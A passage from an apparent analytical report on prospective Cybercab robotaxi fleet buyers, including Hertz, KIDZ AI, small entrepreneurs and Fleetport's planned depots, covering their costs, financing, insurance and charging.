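Wheelchair users who can move to a seat and fold their chair could ride in a Cybercab, but they would have no driver to help them or lift the chair into the trunk. People who have to stay in their wheelchairs need a vehicle with a ramp or lift. Federal rules generally don't require American taxi companies to buy accessible cars, but many cities and public contracts require some. An operator that drives patients to hospital appointments would therefore have to keep its vans and drivers for many of its most dependable customers.

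### Rental and leasing companies

Among the buyers who might use Tesla's app, rental companies are the best equipped to run a fleet. They already park, clean and repair thousands of cars, often near airports, and they know how to borrow against them.

Hertz has been preparing for robotaxis by having its own employees drive for Uber. Gil West, who runs Hertz and was chief operating officer of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi unit, called this an important stepping stone, according to Axios' *Hertz's next act* (2026). The program lets Hertz practice dispatching, safety monitoring, cleaning and charging while people still do the driving. West acknowledged that running robotaxis is different from renting out cars.

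This preparation would be useful to Hertz whether it bought robotaxis or serviced another company's, as Avis does for Waymo in Dallas. Neither Hertz nor Avis is known to have committed to buying Cybercabs or ruled it out. After its losses on Teslas, Hertz would probably want Tesla to agree to a buyback price first, as would a leasing company that knows what happened to MisterGreen.

A rental company might also rent out Cybercabs by the day instead of running them as taxis. A tourist could rent one for a weekend in Austin, and the company wouldn't have to find a new passenger every half hour. But the tourist would be paying for the car and riding without its owner, so Tesla would have to waive two of its November restrictions.

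### Investors buying fleets

Teslarati didn't name the well-known people who had talked about buying fleets, so nobody can check how many cars they wanted or whether they have followed up.

KIDZ AI is the only company known to have said how many robotaxis it might buy. On September 30 it announced that it had sent Tesla a "procurement inquiry" for 500, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleets are the new crypto treasury for zombie companies* (Lambert, 2026). The inquiry is a request for information and doesn't oblige KIDZ AI to buy anything.

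KIDZ AI is listed on Nasdaq but was worth only about $2.4 million. It used to be called Classover Holdings and sold online classes to schoolchildren. In the second quarter of 2026, its service revenue fell 34% to $480,000 and it lost $2.5 million.

At list price, 500 Cybercabs would cost about $15 million, six times what KIDZ AI was worth. The Autonomy Subscription for those cars would cost another $1.8 million a year, nearly all of the company's annual revenue at its second-quarter rate. KIDZ AI would have to raise almost all the money from other people, who could buy Cybercabs directly if Tesla sold them to fleets.

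Lambert thinks the company is attaching a fashionable word to a dying business to lift its share price. Its record supports him. In June 2025, it announced a deal for up to $500 million in convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares), mostly to buy the cryptocurrency Solana, and received an initial $11 million. A year later, it moved on to other crypto projects and AI data centers, and then to robots. The inquiry is stronger evidence of stock traders' excitement about robotaxis than of a future purchase of 500 of them.

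An investor such as a fund with $15 million to spend would have less trouble paying for the cars. It would still need depots and staff in every city, so it would probably hire a rental company or a firm like Flexdrive to run them. The contractor's profit would come out of the investor's return, which is already uncertain.

### Local entrepreneurs

Axios' *Entrepreneurs could hold the key to Tesla's Cybercab plans* describes independent owners who might invest hundreds of thousands of dollars, enough for roughly seven to twenty cars at list price. They are the easiest buyers for Tesla to supply, but also the least able to absorb the loss if the investment fails.

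Seven Cybercabs would cost about $210,000. In the middle case, they would make around $48,000 a year before interest, roughly the pay from one ordinary job. The middle case allows $51,100 a year for servicing the seven cars, and the owner could keep some of that by cleaning them personally at night. A small fleet might therefore suit somebody who wants a job as well as an investment, but it looks much less attractive to somebody who wants passive income.

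Difficulty getting insurance could deter many potential buyers. At the December shareholder meeting, an investor asked whether Tesla would offer dedicated commercial insurance for the Cybercab to help people become owners and fleet operators. 凤凰网 reported that Musk didn't answer yes or no. He said Tesla was concentrating on expanding the car's use while keeping casualties at or near zero, and then explained why sales had been slow. A transport company can ask its existing insurer for a quote, but a first-time owner with seven driverless taxis has no record to show an insurer.

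These buyers also have nowhere to put the cars. Jason Maxwell said in Axios' *Cybercab fleets would need a place to sleep* that "they live in suburbia" and don't want eight robotaxis parked on their street.

### Fleetport and the business of parking

Maxwell, a veteran real estate executive, wants Fleetport to service robotaxis the way full-service gas stations once serviced ordinary cars. If a hub with room for 100 to 250 cars charged the middle case's $20 per car per day for servicing, it would take in between $730,000 and $1.8 million a year when full. Filling it would take about five to twelve fleets of twenty cars.

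There may not be enough of those fleets to fill Maxwell's six planned hubs for years. The hubs would hold 600 to 1,500 cars in total, which could be more than outside buyers get in a year across all cities. Austin is his most promising location because Tesla already runs Cybercabs there, and Potter reported that the first deliveries to private buyers would start there too.

Electricity could be easier to arrange if the cars charged slowly overnight. A fleet of 250 Cybercabs, each driving 130 miles a day, would use about 5.4 megawatt-hours, so charging them over eight hours would take roughly 0.7 megawatts, before losses. By comparison, Brett Hauser, chief executive of the charging company Voltera, says in Axios' *What's next in robotaxis* (2026) that robotaxi depots need 4 to 12 megawatts, which is hard to find in the middle of a city. Fleetport would need much more than 0.7 megawatts if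 many cars came back to fast-charge between the morning and evening rush, so it would have to choose between a cheaper site and busier cars.

Maxwell would also face established competitors such as Voltera, which has built ten sites totaling 40 megawatts for large robotaxi companies. Those customers can sign long contracts that an owner of seven cars can't.

As of early December, there was no sign that Maxwell had reached a deal with Tesla, raised money from institutions or started construction since September. Hubs due to open in 2027 would need permits and power connections soon. Maxwell told Axios that a national rollout of Cybercabs might take "five years or longer."

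Maxwell is betting that robotaxi depots will become a valuable kind of real estate and that controlling the right properties early will be profitable. Being wrong about the date would hurt him less than it would hurt his customers. If Tesla never sells to fleets, he could rent a lot near an airport to Waymo or a car rental company, but an entrepreneur with twenty Cybercabs and no permission to carry passengers would have no such alternative.
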